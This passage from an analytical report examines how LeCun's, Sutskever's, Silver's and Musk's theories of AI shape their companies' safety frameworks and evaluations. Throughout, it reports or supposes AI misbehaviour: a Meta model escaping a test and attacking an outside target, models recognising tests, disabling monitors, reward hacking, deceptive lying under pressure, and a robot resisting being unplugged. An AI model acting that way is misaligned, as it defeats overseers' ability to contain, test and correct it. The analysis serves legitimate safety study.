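C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designers hard-wire and training cannot change. TC is a trainable cost, or critic, which learns to estimate future intrinsic costs and can also represent the goal of the current task. Each part is a weighted sum of several terms. A guardrail is a term in the intrinsic cost that assigns a high cost to dangerous states. Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded limits as examples of what the intrinsic cost should measure.

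Imagine a kitchen robot carrying hot soup to a table three metres away. It moves one metre per second and plans four seconds ahead. The task cost is the number of metres left after each second. A guardrail adds 10 to the cost for each second the robot is within half a metre of a person while carrying something hot. A child is standing beside the direct route, which would bring the robot that close for one second. The robot can also go round a counter, which makes the trip a metre longer.

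| Route | Metres left after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the child | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Round the counter | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The robot goes round the counter because of the guardrail, without which it would go past the child, since 3 is less than 6. The robot carries out only the first action or the first few, then looks at the kitchen again and makes a new plan, so it can change course if the child moves.

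### Why LeCun considers the design safe by construction

Developers make language models safer mainly through further training, in which they show a model many dangerous requests and reward it for refusing. An attacker may still find a wording that the training didn't cover. LeCun says in the talk on Language Log that his systems would be safe by design instead of by fine-tuning. In the kitchen example, nobody trained the robot on children and soup, but the guardrail is part of the calculation behind every plan, so it applies even in a kitchen the robot has never seen.

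LeCun also argues that writing an objective is easier than programming every behaviour, and that an objective copes better with surprises. He wants the intrinsic cost to be fixed, so that neither learning nor outside modification can make the system drift towards bad behaviour. The robot could keep learning about kitchens for years while the penalty for approaching a child stayed at 10. DeepMind's safety plan defers work on this danger, known as goal drift.

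The argument holds only if the cost describes harm correctly, the predictions are accurate, and the safe plan has a lower cost than the unsafe one. If the way round the counter were six metres long and the robot planned six seconds ahead, the safe route would have a task cost of 15 (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0), and the robot would pass the child instead, at a cost of 13.

Designers could prevent this by rejecting every plan that breaks a guardrail, whatever it saves. AMI Labs may mean such a rule when it describes planning "subject to safety guardrails". But a strict rule can leave a robot with no permitted plan. A robot holding soup can then usually stand still, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't acceptably stop.

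### Wrong costs, wrong predictions and a planner that finds both

A guardrail protects only what its designers thought of. The one in the kitchen counts only people, so the robot could still spill soup on a dog. It also covers only the next four seconds, so the robot might leave the bowl at the edge of the table, where the child could pull it down a minute later. The critic is supposed to predict later harm, but it learns from experience and has little basis for predicting a scald if the robot has never encountered one.

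LeCun's own examples show how hard it is to choose the costs. The terms he considers obvious for a robot mostly protect the robot itself from excessive force, dangerous heat or a low battery. He suggests that designers might add social drives, so that the robot enjoys praise and finds human pain unpleasant. But a robot that enjoys praise has a reason to flatter people, and one with a cost for low energy has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. These terms are fixed, so training can't correct them.

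Other modules can also weaken the hard-wired cost. In the 2022 design, the configurator sets the weight of each term to suit the current task, and LeCun does not exempt the intrinsic terms. If it multiplied the kitchen guardrail by 0.2, the penalty would fall from 10 to 2 and the robot would pass the child at a total cost of 5. The guardrail also depends on the encoder detecting the child. If later training made the encoder worse at recognising a child crouching behind a chair, the formula would stay the same but would add no penalty when the encoder missed the child.

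Prediction errors can have the same effect. Suppose the planner averages the cost over the predicted futures, and the world model gives only a 20% chance that the child will still be beside the route. The expected cost of the direct route is then 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5, which is less than 6, so the robot takes it. If the real chance is 90%, the expected cost is actually 12, and the robot has made the wrong choice.

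Even rare errors matter, because the planner tends to select the paths where they occur. Suppose it compares 1,000 slightly different paths past the child, and the world model misses the danger on one path in 200. About five dangerous paths will have a predicted cost of 3, and the planner will choose one of them over the safe route, which has a cost of 6. If the errors are independent, there is a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.995^1000) that at least one dangerous path will look safe, so the robot will almost always choose a dangerous path even though the world model is correct for 99.5% of paths.

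The design also has a fast mode that lets the system act without consulting its world model or cost function. LeCun includes it because planning is slow, and compares it to human habits. The system learns these habits by imitating its own earlier plans. A robot that has carried soup through an empty kitchen hundreds of times could take the same direct route out of habit when the kitchen is no longer empty, and the guardrail would detect the danger only afterwards.

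### LeCun's replies

LeCun anticipated some of the difficulty with prediction. He wants world models to represent several possible futures, and his planner makes a new plan after every few actions. In the kitchen, the robot would look at the child again before reaching them. This corrects random errors if the robot can still stop in time, but not errors the model repeats each time it looks.

LeCun also points out that a system with a world model can try out dangerous actions in simulation. A car could learn, without leaving the road, that it will skid if it takes a bend too fast. This is a safety advantage over learning by trial and error, although it depends on how well the model simulates a skid.

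He has said less about how to write the cost functions. On Twitter he argued that alignment would be manageable and less difficult than many people claim, but added that this was speculation until somebody had a design for human-level AI. That caution is reasonable, and it applies equally to the claim that his design is safe by construction. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a response to criticism of the 2022 paper, is fairly sympathetic to the design, but even it suggests changes that might solve the problem rather than defending the design as it stands.

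LeCun's design has one clear advantage over a language model, which is that engineers can read a hard-wired guardrail and test it separately, whereas a trained refusal is spread over billions of weights. But engineers still have to decide what counts as harm and check that the world model's predictions are right. They also have to supply more of the values themselves, because the design lacks the starting point that a language model gets from human writing.

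### How much say LeCun had at Meta

Meta is a useful test of whether a leader's theory shapes safety work only if LeCun had some influence over the company's safety policy, and there is little sign that he did. The company would otherwise seem ideal for this test, because its main AI products didn't fit his theory.

LeCun said at Davos that he left Meta partly because it was focusing exclusively on language models and spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres. He also said that his views had made him unpopular at the company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was pursuing superintelligence by a route LeCun rejected. The safety framework that Meta published while LeCun was there assigned release decisions to an unnamed "leadership team" and gave the chief AI scientist no role.

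The dates also suggest that Meta changed course before LeCun left, so his departure looks more like a result of Meta's strategy than a cause of it. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta released its first Muse model in April 2026, after nine months of rebuilding its methods. That work must have begun around July 2025, four months before LeCun left. Meta called the model the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which the company confirms that each generation works before training a larger one.

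### Meta's two safety frameworks

Meta's first *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026. By then Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, was Meta's chief AI officer.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, and loss of control |
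| Critical level | A model that uniquely enables a threat scenario | A model that could contribute substantially to one while still in development, or uniquely enable one despite safeguards |
| Response at that level | Stop development until Meta finds adequate safeguards | Continue only with safeguards that Meta has tested and found sufficient |
| Who approves a release | An unnamed leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |
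| Main publications | Research papers and short descriptions of each model | A detailed safety report for each frontier release, and a document on how models should behave |

The 2025 framework matches LeCun's theory only in part. Meta said it kept its list of risks short to avoid spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks" from abilities its technology might not plausibly have. It mentioned automated AI research only as something that could enhance a model's other abilities, and deception only as something that could spoil a test. This is consistent with LeCun's low opinion of language models. But the dangers Meta prepared for were forms of misuse, which his theory makes least important, and the framework had no category for errors in a world model. The test Meta singled out, CyberSecEval, was about cybersecurity.

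The new category is much closer to what the theory of scaling predicts. Meta defines loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and being unable to regain it. Meta looks for failures in two of the controls it relies on, rather than trying to list every catastrophe that might follow. Testing before release could fail if AI research accelerated so much that new abilities appeared faster than Meta could test for them, or if models behaved differently when they recognised a test. Monitoring could fail if a model disabled its monitors or learned to avoid them.

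Meta's safety framework changed more than the theory that guided its products. Meta was already building ever larger language models in February 2025, when its framework left out loss of control. Meta's ambition did change, since the 2026 framework opens by promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, and a company that expects superintelligence has more reason to fear losing control of it. New managers, more capable models and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, could also account for the change in the framework. The comparison is therefore better evidence about Meta under Zuckerberg than about LeCun, and it only weakly supports the idea that theories shape safety work.

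### What Meta's new team tested, and what it missed

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the framework together with the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the first Muse model. Staff from Meta's preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team and its AI security team wrote the report. They judged that the model probably posed a high chemical or biological risk before safeguards, and rated the risk of loss of control "moderate or lower".

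They reasoned mainly that Muse Spark wasn't capable enough. It scored 15.8 on a test of machine-learning engineering, against 52.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, although Meta suspects that Opus sometimes remembered winning solutions. Muse Spark also struggled to pursue a hidden aim while doing another job. Its behaviour was less reassuring, with a score of 47.7 on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents, on which both Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored zero.

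Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta's staff checked whether this changed the model's behaviour and found that it did in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or affected the decision to release the model. This was a sensible check on one of the failures named in the framework, but a model clever enough to hide the effect could still have passed, a limitation stated in the report.

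Wang's arrival may have influenced Meta's choice of tests. Meta used PropensityBench, which University of Maryland researchers built with Scale AI, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. Wang came from Scale AI, which worked on evaluating language models, so he would probably favour more of this testing whatever he thought about the path to general AI.

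In July, Meta (2026) again rated loss of control "moderate or lower" for its next model, Muse Spark 1.1. On 5 August the company disclosed that the model had reached the public internet during a cybersecurity test and broken into a real outside target. In a letter to Zuckerberg, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment, its detection of unusual behaviour and its rules for weakening a model's safeguards during tests. Meta was the third major AI lab to report such an incident, after Anthropic and OpenAI (Osmonbekov, 2026).

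Meta's definition of loss of control includes containment, but the two failures it measures concern testing and monitoring. A model can break out of a test environment without causing either, so the rating was a poor measure of the danger that arose. The framework also lets a small update keep the rating of the model it modifies, so, as at Google, a model could change gradually without a full reassessment.

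LeCun blames the year's incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he does not fear that AI will wipe out humanity. He is right that better containment would have stopped the Muse break-in, but a leak explains only how the model reached the internet, not why it attacked what it found there. An agent with a world model would also need a secure sandbox, at least until its designers had shown that its guardrails worked.

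### AMI Labs

LeCun has much more influence at AMI Labs than he had at Meta, so the company is a better test of his theory. *AMI Labs*, a page by the investor Serena, lists Alexandre LeBrun as chief executive and Saining Xie as chief science officer, with offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore. AMI describes its systems as "controllable and safe" and plans to sell them for uses where reliability matters most, including factories, robots and healthcare.

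AMI Labs' home page contains no safety framework, capability thresholds or test results. It names seven founders but not their roles, so it doesn't show whether anyone is responsible for safety. The company's youth alone could explain the lack of a framework, but so could LeCun's theory. If safety is part of the design, the engineers who build the system are already doing the safety work, and a separate set of rules may seem unnecessary.

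AMI publicly describes safety as a matter of reliability and control and doesn't mention misuse, which fits the prediction. The emphasis on reliability is weak evidence by itself, because factory and hospital customers would demand it from any supplier. The omission of misuse is more significant because AMI also promises to release its work as open source. A hard-wired guardrail can resist training, but anyone with a copy of the code could delete it, or give a robot a harmful task and set the guardrail's weight to zero. LeCun's requirement that outsiders be unable to modify the intrinsic cost is hard to reconcile with releasing the whole system.

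The clearest sign that LeCun's theory was directing AMI's safety work would be research on guardrails, such as how to write a cost function that penalizes harm, test it and stop a planner from exploiting it. In his 2022 paper, LeCun spends a few paragraphs on what the intrinsic cost should contain and calls the world model the main obstacle to progress in AI for decades to come. AMI's home page also has several sentences on world models and a single phrase on guardrails.

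## Sutskever and Silver: systems that learn from experience

LeCun wants to hard-wire a machine's most important objectives so that learning can never change them. Ilya Sutskever and David Silver, who also left large labs, put more trust in learning. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was once its chief scientist, and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind before he founded Ineffable Intelligence. Both think current models learn badly and want systems that keep learning after release. Given these views, we would expect them to prepare for values that drift and to put little faith in a single test before release.

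### Sutskever's eager student

In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that an "age of scaling" had run from about 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to research. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and expected current methods to make some further progress and then stall. METR has since found that progress at Anthropic sped up. That counts against an early stall, but Sutskever didn't say when he expected one. He thought the system he has in mind was 5 to 20 years away.

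His main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people. They need far more examples, and what they learn carries over less reliably to new situations. Evolution may explain part of the gap, since it gave people excellent vision, but people also learn algebra and programming well, and these are too recent for people to have evolved to learn them. Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning. Part of it may be a value function, a running sense of how well things are going. For example, a learner driver who takes a corner badly knows it at once, without being told by an examiner.

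He therefore defines superintelligence as a mind that can learn every job, rather than one that already knows them all. He compares it to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows very little and learns to be a programmer or a doctor. He says people aren't general intelligences in the usual sense either, because they lack most knowledge and learn what they need.

SSI originally planned a "straight shot", building superintelligence before releasing anything so as to keep its research away from commercial pressure. Sutskever told Patel that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually and early, and that this might change the company's plans. He thinks even AI researchers can't really imagine very powerful systems until they see them, and he expects that seeing them will lead governments to act and make companies much more paranoid about safety. Gradual release also follows from his definition,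 because a system that learns each job by doing it has to start work before it can do the job well.

### Care for sentient life

Sutskever also wants companies to build AI that cares about sentient life. He thinks this may be easier than making it care about people alone, because he expects the AI to be sentient too. He suggests that people feel some sympathy for animals because they understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so a system with this aim might not give people much weight. Sutskever accepted that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. He added that a cap on the power of the strongest systems would help, though he didn't know how to impose one.

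Nobody knows how to give a machine this kind of concern, and Sutskever admits it is difficult. He finds it mysterious that evolution made people care about their social standing, since the body has no sensor for it as it has for smell. He considered whether evolution tied the desire to a fixed place in the brain, but rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the other half.

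Sutskever regards learning human values badly, and pursuing them badly in unfamiliar situations, as failures to generalise. The discovery that made SSI's system a good learner might therefore also make it safe, which explains why a company devoted to safety would spend its time on the theory of learning. But a system could understand what people value without having it as a goal, just as a con artist can understand a victim's hopes without wanting to fulfil them.

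When Patel asked what set SSI's safety plan apart, Sutskever cited its technical approach and predicted that all the companies' alignment strategies would converge as AI became more powerful. If he is right, leaders' theories will matter less to safety work as general AI gets closer.

### Silver's rewards from the world

Sutskever suspects the answer may be to avoid building a reinforcement learning agent "in the usual sense", because a very powerful system pursuing even a sensible goal single-mindedly could do things people would hate. Silver is betting his company on reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and his former teacher Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the method, argue that AI is using up the human data worth learning from, and that imitation can't produce discoveries people haven't made. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started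 with about 100,000 formal proofs, generated a hundred million more through trial and error, and reached medal standard at the mathematics olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over months or years from a continuous stream of experience. They propose what they call a grounded reward, which would come from the consequences of an action rather than an expert's opinion of it beforehand. For example, an expert who marks cake recipes by reading them will mark down a strange one that tastes wonderful, whereas a reward based on what people say after eating the cake would favour it.

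A single measurement makes a poor goal, so they would combine several and let the user's feedback adjust how each is weighted. Suppose a health assistant is choosing between two plans for a user who wants to get fitter. At first, its reward is the hours of sleep per night plus the thousands of steps per day. The user follows the plan with the higher reward, feels exhausted and complains, so the assistant starts counting each hour of sleep four times.

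| Plan | Hours of sleep | Thousands of steps | Reward at first | Reward after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late runs | 6 | 12 | 18 | 36 |
| Early nights | 8 | 6 | 14 | 38 |

The assistant now recommends early nights. In general, let w stand for the weights in the reward, π(w) for the behaviour that earns the most reward under those weights, and F for the user's satisfaction. The agent learns π(w) by trial and error, while a slower process looks for the w that maximises

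F(π(w)).

In this theory, an agent learns from millions of its own actions and can't wait for a person to grade each one, so a little human feedback has to steer a great deal of independent learning. Silver and Sutton apply this idea to the familiar story of a machine that turns the world into paperclips. They argue that people would show concern long before the end, and the system would change its reward in response. They compare this to the way people revise each other's goals, and admit that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

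### What user feedback can miss

An agent can raise F without helping anyone. The health assistant could improve the user's sleep, or it could learn to ask for a rating on Saturday mornings, when the user may rate it higher. Silver and Sutton also want agents to have a world model that predicts their future conversations with the user. An agent that foresees a complaint could avoid it by behaving better or by hiding the cause. Silver and Sutton's safeguard works best against mistakes that are slow, visible and reversible. People would have time to object to a paperclip factory that grows for years, but they may not have time if an assistant recommends the wrong dose of a heart drug.

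Silver and Sutton also acknowledge in the essay that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods, and that agents may be harder to interpret if they stop thinking in human terms. They consider it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect agents to find better ones. OpenAI's main safety bet depends on models reasoning in words a monitor can read, so it would be of little use with agents that think in another medium. Silver's theory therefore gives his company a strong reason to find a different safety method.

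They also see a natural brake on self-improvement, because an agent that learns from the physical world has to wait for the results. Even a drug designed by AI needs trials that take time. But Silver told WIRED, in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, that Ineffable has chosen to train its agents in simulations. This weakens the argument, because a simulated year can pass in an afternoon. Simulations also have no real users who can complain.

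Silver sees a safety advantage in simulations because researchers can watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. This is a sensible test, but good behaviour may depend on the rules of the simulated world. If weak agents help a strong one build a shelter after it shares food with them, the strong agent learns to share because sharing earns reward. It may stop in a setting where the weak agents have nothing to offer. Researchers could check for this by varying the rules, though they can't vary everything.

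Sutton, who has co-founded another company, Oak Lab, doubts that any simulation is enough. He argues that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting what it has learned, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. If agents must keep correcting their skills, they probably must also keep correcting what they have learned about good conduct.

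### Marblestone's argument for human text

Ineffable's design goes further than the essay. AlphaProof began with human proofs, but Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia has invested in Ineffable, describe a system with no pretraining in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Adam Marblestone, the former DeepMind scientist who thinks language models may be the safer kind of AI, has raised an objection that applies to this design.

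Marblestone told Transformer that the values a language model absorbs from human writing average out to something fairly normal, so developers need only adjust the model to be honest, helpful and harmless. A system that starts from nothing has no such values to adjust, and it gives no weight to anything its reward leaves out. He thinks the industry may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models first.

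OpenAI's boat race shows what a reward can leave out. The game gave points for hitting targets, and the designers assumed that collecting them would lead the boat to the finish. Suppose the targets along the course are worth 500 points in total, and a boat can earn 30 points every ten seconds by circling through three targets that keep reappearing. After three minutes, a circling boat has 540 points (18 × 30) and can continue, while a boat that finishes has 500 and stops. OpenAI's agents did circle, which was not an error, because their only guide to the goal was points. A language model would know that the aim is to finish because it has read about many races.

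Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed Ventures, one of Silver's investors, told WIRED that Silver's approach may be better for alignment because it depends less on learning from human behaviour. People lie and cheat, and a model that imitates them may learn to do the same. But an agent can also discover deception without any examples. A program that learns poker by playing against itself can learn to bluff, because bluffing wins money. Removing human text takes away good examples as well as bad ones, and an agent can still have an incentive to deceive.

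Silver could reply more convincingly that somebody watching the boat would notice the circling within minutes and change the reward. His plan relies on this kind of correction, which works when the problem is easy to see. People would find it harder to notice that an agent managing a hospital had shortened the waiting list by discouraging the sickest patients from joining.

Training on human text doesn't guarantee safe behaviour either, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had learned from plenty of it. Language models now go through a great deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining, and the more it shapes their behaviour, the less protection pretraining may provide. The gap between language models and systems that learn from experience is therefore narrower than it was at the time of OpenAI's boat experiment.

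Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, discusses how human-like an AI's motivations have to be. A machine that reliably stayed within its instructions and accepted correction might be safe even if it cared about nothing people care about. But its designers would have to instill both behaviors through reward alone, and the boat example shows how easily a reward can produce behavior its designers didn't intend. Marblestone's argument doesn't prove that Silver's agents will be dangerous, but it does mean Ineffable has more safety work to do than a company that starts with a language model.

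The argument may not apply to SSI, because Sutskever hasn't said whether his system will learn from human text. He mentioned a different recipe for pretraining as one possible way forward.

### Passing in March and failing in June

Sutskever's students would keep changing on the job, whatever they start with. For example, an insurance company might hire one to handle claims. In March, evaluators give it 50 valid claims that each lack a receipt. It passes by writing to all 50 customers to ask for the receipt.

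Then it starts work and learns from its results, with a reward for closing files quickly. Asking for a receipt adds an hour of work. Rejecting the claim adds nothing unless the customer appeals. Only one customer in ten does, and an appeal takes three hours, so a rejection adds 0.3 hours on average, less than a third of the time added by asking. The system rejects a few more claims each week. In June the evaluators repeat the test and it rejects 40 of the 50. Nobody attacked it or gave it a bad instruction, and the March result was correct for the system as it was then.

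In between, the system may have stopped caring about treating customers properly and started caring about closing files. Or it may always have cared about closing files, and only learned in April that few customers appeal. The evaluators could have caught the second problem in March by telling the system during the test how rare appeals are. To catch the first, they would have to put a copy through three months of simulated work and then test it, or test the system again in June, because in March the system would not have had the motive yet.

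The user feedback that Silver and Sutton rely on might not help here, because the user is the insurance company, which is pleased to see its costs fall. The customers have reason to complain, but most of them have given up. Although the essay suggests that agents could notice distress and change their behaviour, someone would have to include the customers' distress in the reward.

Gradual release would help if the insurer tried the system in ten offices and waited until June before extending it to a thousand, but it would fail if the insurer expanded in May on the strength of the March test. The release has to be slower than the drift, and nobody knows the speed of the drift in advance. The problem grows if many copies learn different jobs and then pool what they know, a possibility Patel raised with Sutskever. A habit picked up in a claims office could then turn up in a hospital. Checking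 a system in 1,000 different jobs every month would take 12,000 tests a year, whereas Google's framework requires checks only when a round of training ends.

Both leaders' plans fit the prediction in that neither relies on a single test before release. But they talk about learning during use mainly as a way to make AI safer. Sutskever expects society to adapt as it sees more of the technology, and Silver and Sutton expect the agent to adapt to people's objections. Neither leader has explained how to detect a system whose values are getting worse while its users are content.

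### What the companies have published, and whom they have hired

Neither company appears to have published a safety framework. SSI keeps its research secret. Sutskever is its chief executive, and Daniel Levy, who worked with him at OpenAI, is president. The third founder, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025. In July 2026, 33 people listed SSI as their employer on LinkedIn, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Such a small company may have no separate safety team, and SSI would probably say that all its staff work on safety.

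Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that four of Ineffable's six new cofounders worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on a program that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. The other two were the head of research at another AI company and a partner in a venture capital firm. Their responsibilities include reinforcement learning, science, computing infrastructure, engineering, fundraising and operations, according to 中财网's *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能* (2026). That account lists no one in charge of safety. Silver may be handling safety himself or may have given it to someone more junior, but the appointments don't suggest that his theory has made safety research a priority.

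Outside pressure hasn't filled the gap. The British state invested in Ineffable through a fund in April 2026, and the government's announcement, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, contains no safety condition. The fund usually invests £1 million to £10 million, which would buy little influence over a company that has raised $1.1 billion.

It would be unfair to call all of this neglect, because most safety frameworks are largely about what a lab must do before release, and Ineffable had nothing to release. SSI also still had no product in late August, when Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a launch might be near. But the lack of a product is a weaker excuse than it was before 2026, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, and so was the agent that reached the internet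 in September. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that SSI expects its computing power to grow tenfold within a year. A company on that scale needs rules for training runs even if it has no customers.

Secrecy explains SSI's silence better than Ineffable's. Sutskever told Patel that he had many opinions about how to make machines generalise as people do, but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. If the same idea would make a system both capable and safe, SSI can't publish its safety research without helping its rivals, a problem most labs don't have. But SSI could publish a safety framework without revealing its methods, stating which abilities would make it stop a training run and who would decide. It could also give an independent safety evaluator access to its guarded research on terms similar to Nvidia's, which examined that research before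 investing, according to 智东西.

SSI's first product could show whether the company has neglected safety or has only been quiet about it. The Hebrew edition of Globes reports that SSI wants to overcome the memory limits of existing models and let them adapt to each user in real time. If the product does this by keeping notes, its weights can stay fixed, and evaluators will still learn a good deal from testing it before release. If its weights change with use, SSI will have to decide how often to retest it and when to withdraw a copy that has gone wrong. SSI could publish those rules without explaining how the system learns.

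## Musk's companies and the makers of general-purpose robots

Unlike SSI and Ineffable, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has published a safety framework. For a time the framework included a numerical test that closely matched Musk's theory of safe AI. xAI is now part of SpaceX and operates as SpaceXAI. Tesla, which Musk also runs, is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus.

Musk's first claim is that an AI will be safe if it seeks the truth above all. He told Fox News in April 2023 that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. In several interviews he has used HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as a warning. HAL has to take the astronauts to a mysterious object without letting them learn about it, and on Musk's reading it kills them to satisfy both orders. He still uses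 the idea of truth-seeking to promote his models, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors.

His second claim is that general AI will come partly through contact with the physical world. In January 2022 he wrote on Twitter that Tesla's AI might play a role in AGI because it trains against the outside world, especially once Optimus arrives. The two claims fit together because physical feedback, such as the collapse of a bridge a robot has built, can expose an error that a model could otherwise repeat because all its written sources share it.

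The HAL argument is a good reason not to order an AI to deceive its users, but it doesn't show that a truthful AI will be kind to them. Scientists dissect mice even though they find them interesting, and a poisoner needs accurate chemistry. At the launch of Grok 4, Musk himself admitted he was worried about creating an intelligence far greater than our own, but concluded that "most likely, it'll be good", according to PYMNTS's *AI Models*.

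If Musk's theory shapes safety work, xAI should put most weight on honesty, and Tesla on physical injury.

### An honesty test as a safety threshold

At first xAI did what the theory predicts. Its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025), covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. The only numerical condition for release under loss of control was that the model had to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK. The December 2025 version, xAI (2025), kept that condition.

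MASK, which has 1,000 questions according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. Suppose a model is asked whether a battery has ever caught fire and says yes. The tester then tells it to act as the manufacturer's press officer and has a customer ask the same question. If the model now says no, it has lied. The test measures honesty separately from knowledge, so a model that had wrongly believed from the start that the battery was safe would be mistaken but not lying if it told the customer so.

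A model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and pass. The same framework required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. The two tests measure different things, but one would not expect a leader who thinks honesty is what makes AI safe to set the looser limit for lying.

xAI's advisers may also have influenced the choice of test. Dan Hendrycks, who has advised the company on safety since 2023, co-wrote both MASK and WMDP, a test of weapons knowledge that the framework also uses. xAI justifies the honesty test in the framework on the grounds that deception and sycophancy (flattering users or giving in to them) may make loss of control more likely, an idea that is common among safety researchers and doesn't depend on Musk. Even so, none of the other labs' frameworks described so far makes an honesty score a condition of release. This requirement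 is one of the clearest cases of a leader's theory becoming a threshold, even if others supplied the test.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a September 2025 critique, points out that the threshold did not stop xAI from releasing Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers that scored 71.9% for dishonesty. The company reasoned that people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. But a coding agent can change files and run programs, so it has more opportunity than a chatbot to do something its developers can't undo.

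### What an honesty score leaves out

The same critique argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That is a little harsh, because an honest model is easier to supervise. If an agent has switched off a monitor and admits it when asked, staff can do something about it, but they have to think to ask. In its Grok 4.1 card, xAI defines deception as knowingly making false statements that the model intends people to believe, so the definition doesn't cover an agent that switches off the monitor and keeps quiet.

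MASK also tests single answers, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage over many steps. A model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, a problem xAI acknowledges in its framework.

xAI's second check on honesty is public scrutiny. Grok answers people on the social network X, where anyone can see and criticise its replies, and the December framework describes this as a way to find risks quickly. This fits the company's belief that open argument leads to truth, but it works less well for agents inside a customer's private code. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 to programmers and office workers first, in August 2026, and planned to add it to X later, so the public couldn't watch it there at launch.

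### The pass mark disappears

xAI dropped MASK and all numerical thresholds from the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026). The framework has four categories of risk, taken from the European Union's code of practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. xAI still calls loss-of-control scenarios speculative, but it now promises to guard against them by supervising models, training them against deception and sycophancy, and testing agents in sandboxes. It will release a model if the remaining risk is "acceptable", which it judges using risk tiers that the framework doesn't set out.

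Musk's theory hadn't changed. The new framework opens with a mission to understand the universe through "maximally truth-seeking" AI. But xAI now followed the European code. This suggests the theory had some influence on xAI's first choice of test, but not enough to keep that test in the rules.

SpaceXAI still measures honesty. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5, on a revised test called MASK-Rectified. In this version, a false answer no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That exception is sensible for a model asked to play a villain, but it makes the press officer in the battery example a borderline case, and a lenient grader could use it to excuse most of the lies the original test was designed to catch. Because of this change, the new scores can't be compared with the 71.9%.

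In April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) treated loss of control as one of two main risks and included an automated audit for deception, sabotage and overconfidence. The August card has no section on loss of control. Its chapter on behaviour covers only honesty and sycophancy, although the June framework promised sandbox tests of agents. The card also states that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's safety thresholds for knowledge of biology and chemistry, but outsiders can't check this because the framework gives no figures.

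Some of xAI's work on preventing misuse is stronger. The company's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) cites an analysis by LatchBio, an outside firm, in which Grok 4.6 was the best model tested at refusing dangerous biology tasks disguised as ordinary research. The truth-seeking theory doesn't predict this work, and is in some tension with a model that withholds true facts about pathogens.

The omission of automated research from the framework's four categories is more striking. SpaceXAI's August card has a chapter on how well Grok can help build its own successors, and describes a trial in which an early version spent five hours trying to speed up the company's chat service. It worked through 297 ideas, and three of its changes went into use, with small gains of 1.5% for writing answers and 3.1% for reading prompts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind count this kind of ability towards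 a safety threshold, but SpaceXAI presents it only as progress.

Staff turnover may have contributed to the changes. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026, by which time half of the founding team had gone (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*).

### How often Grok cheats

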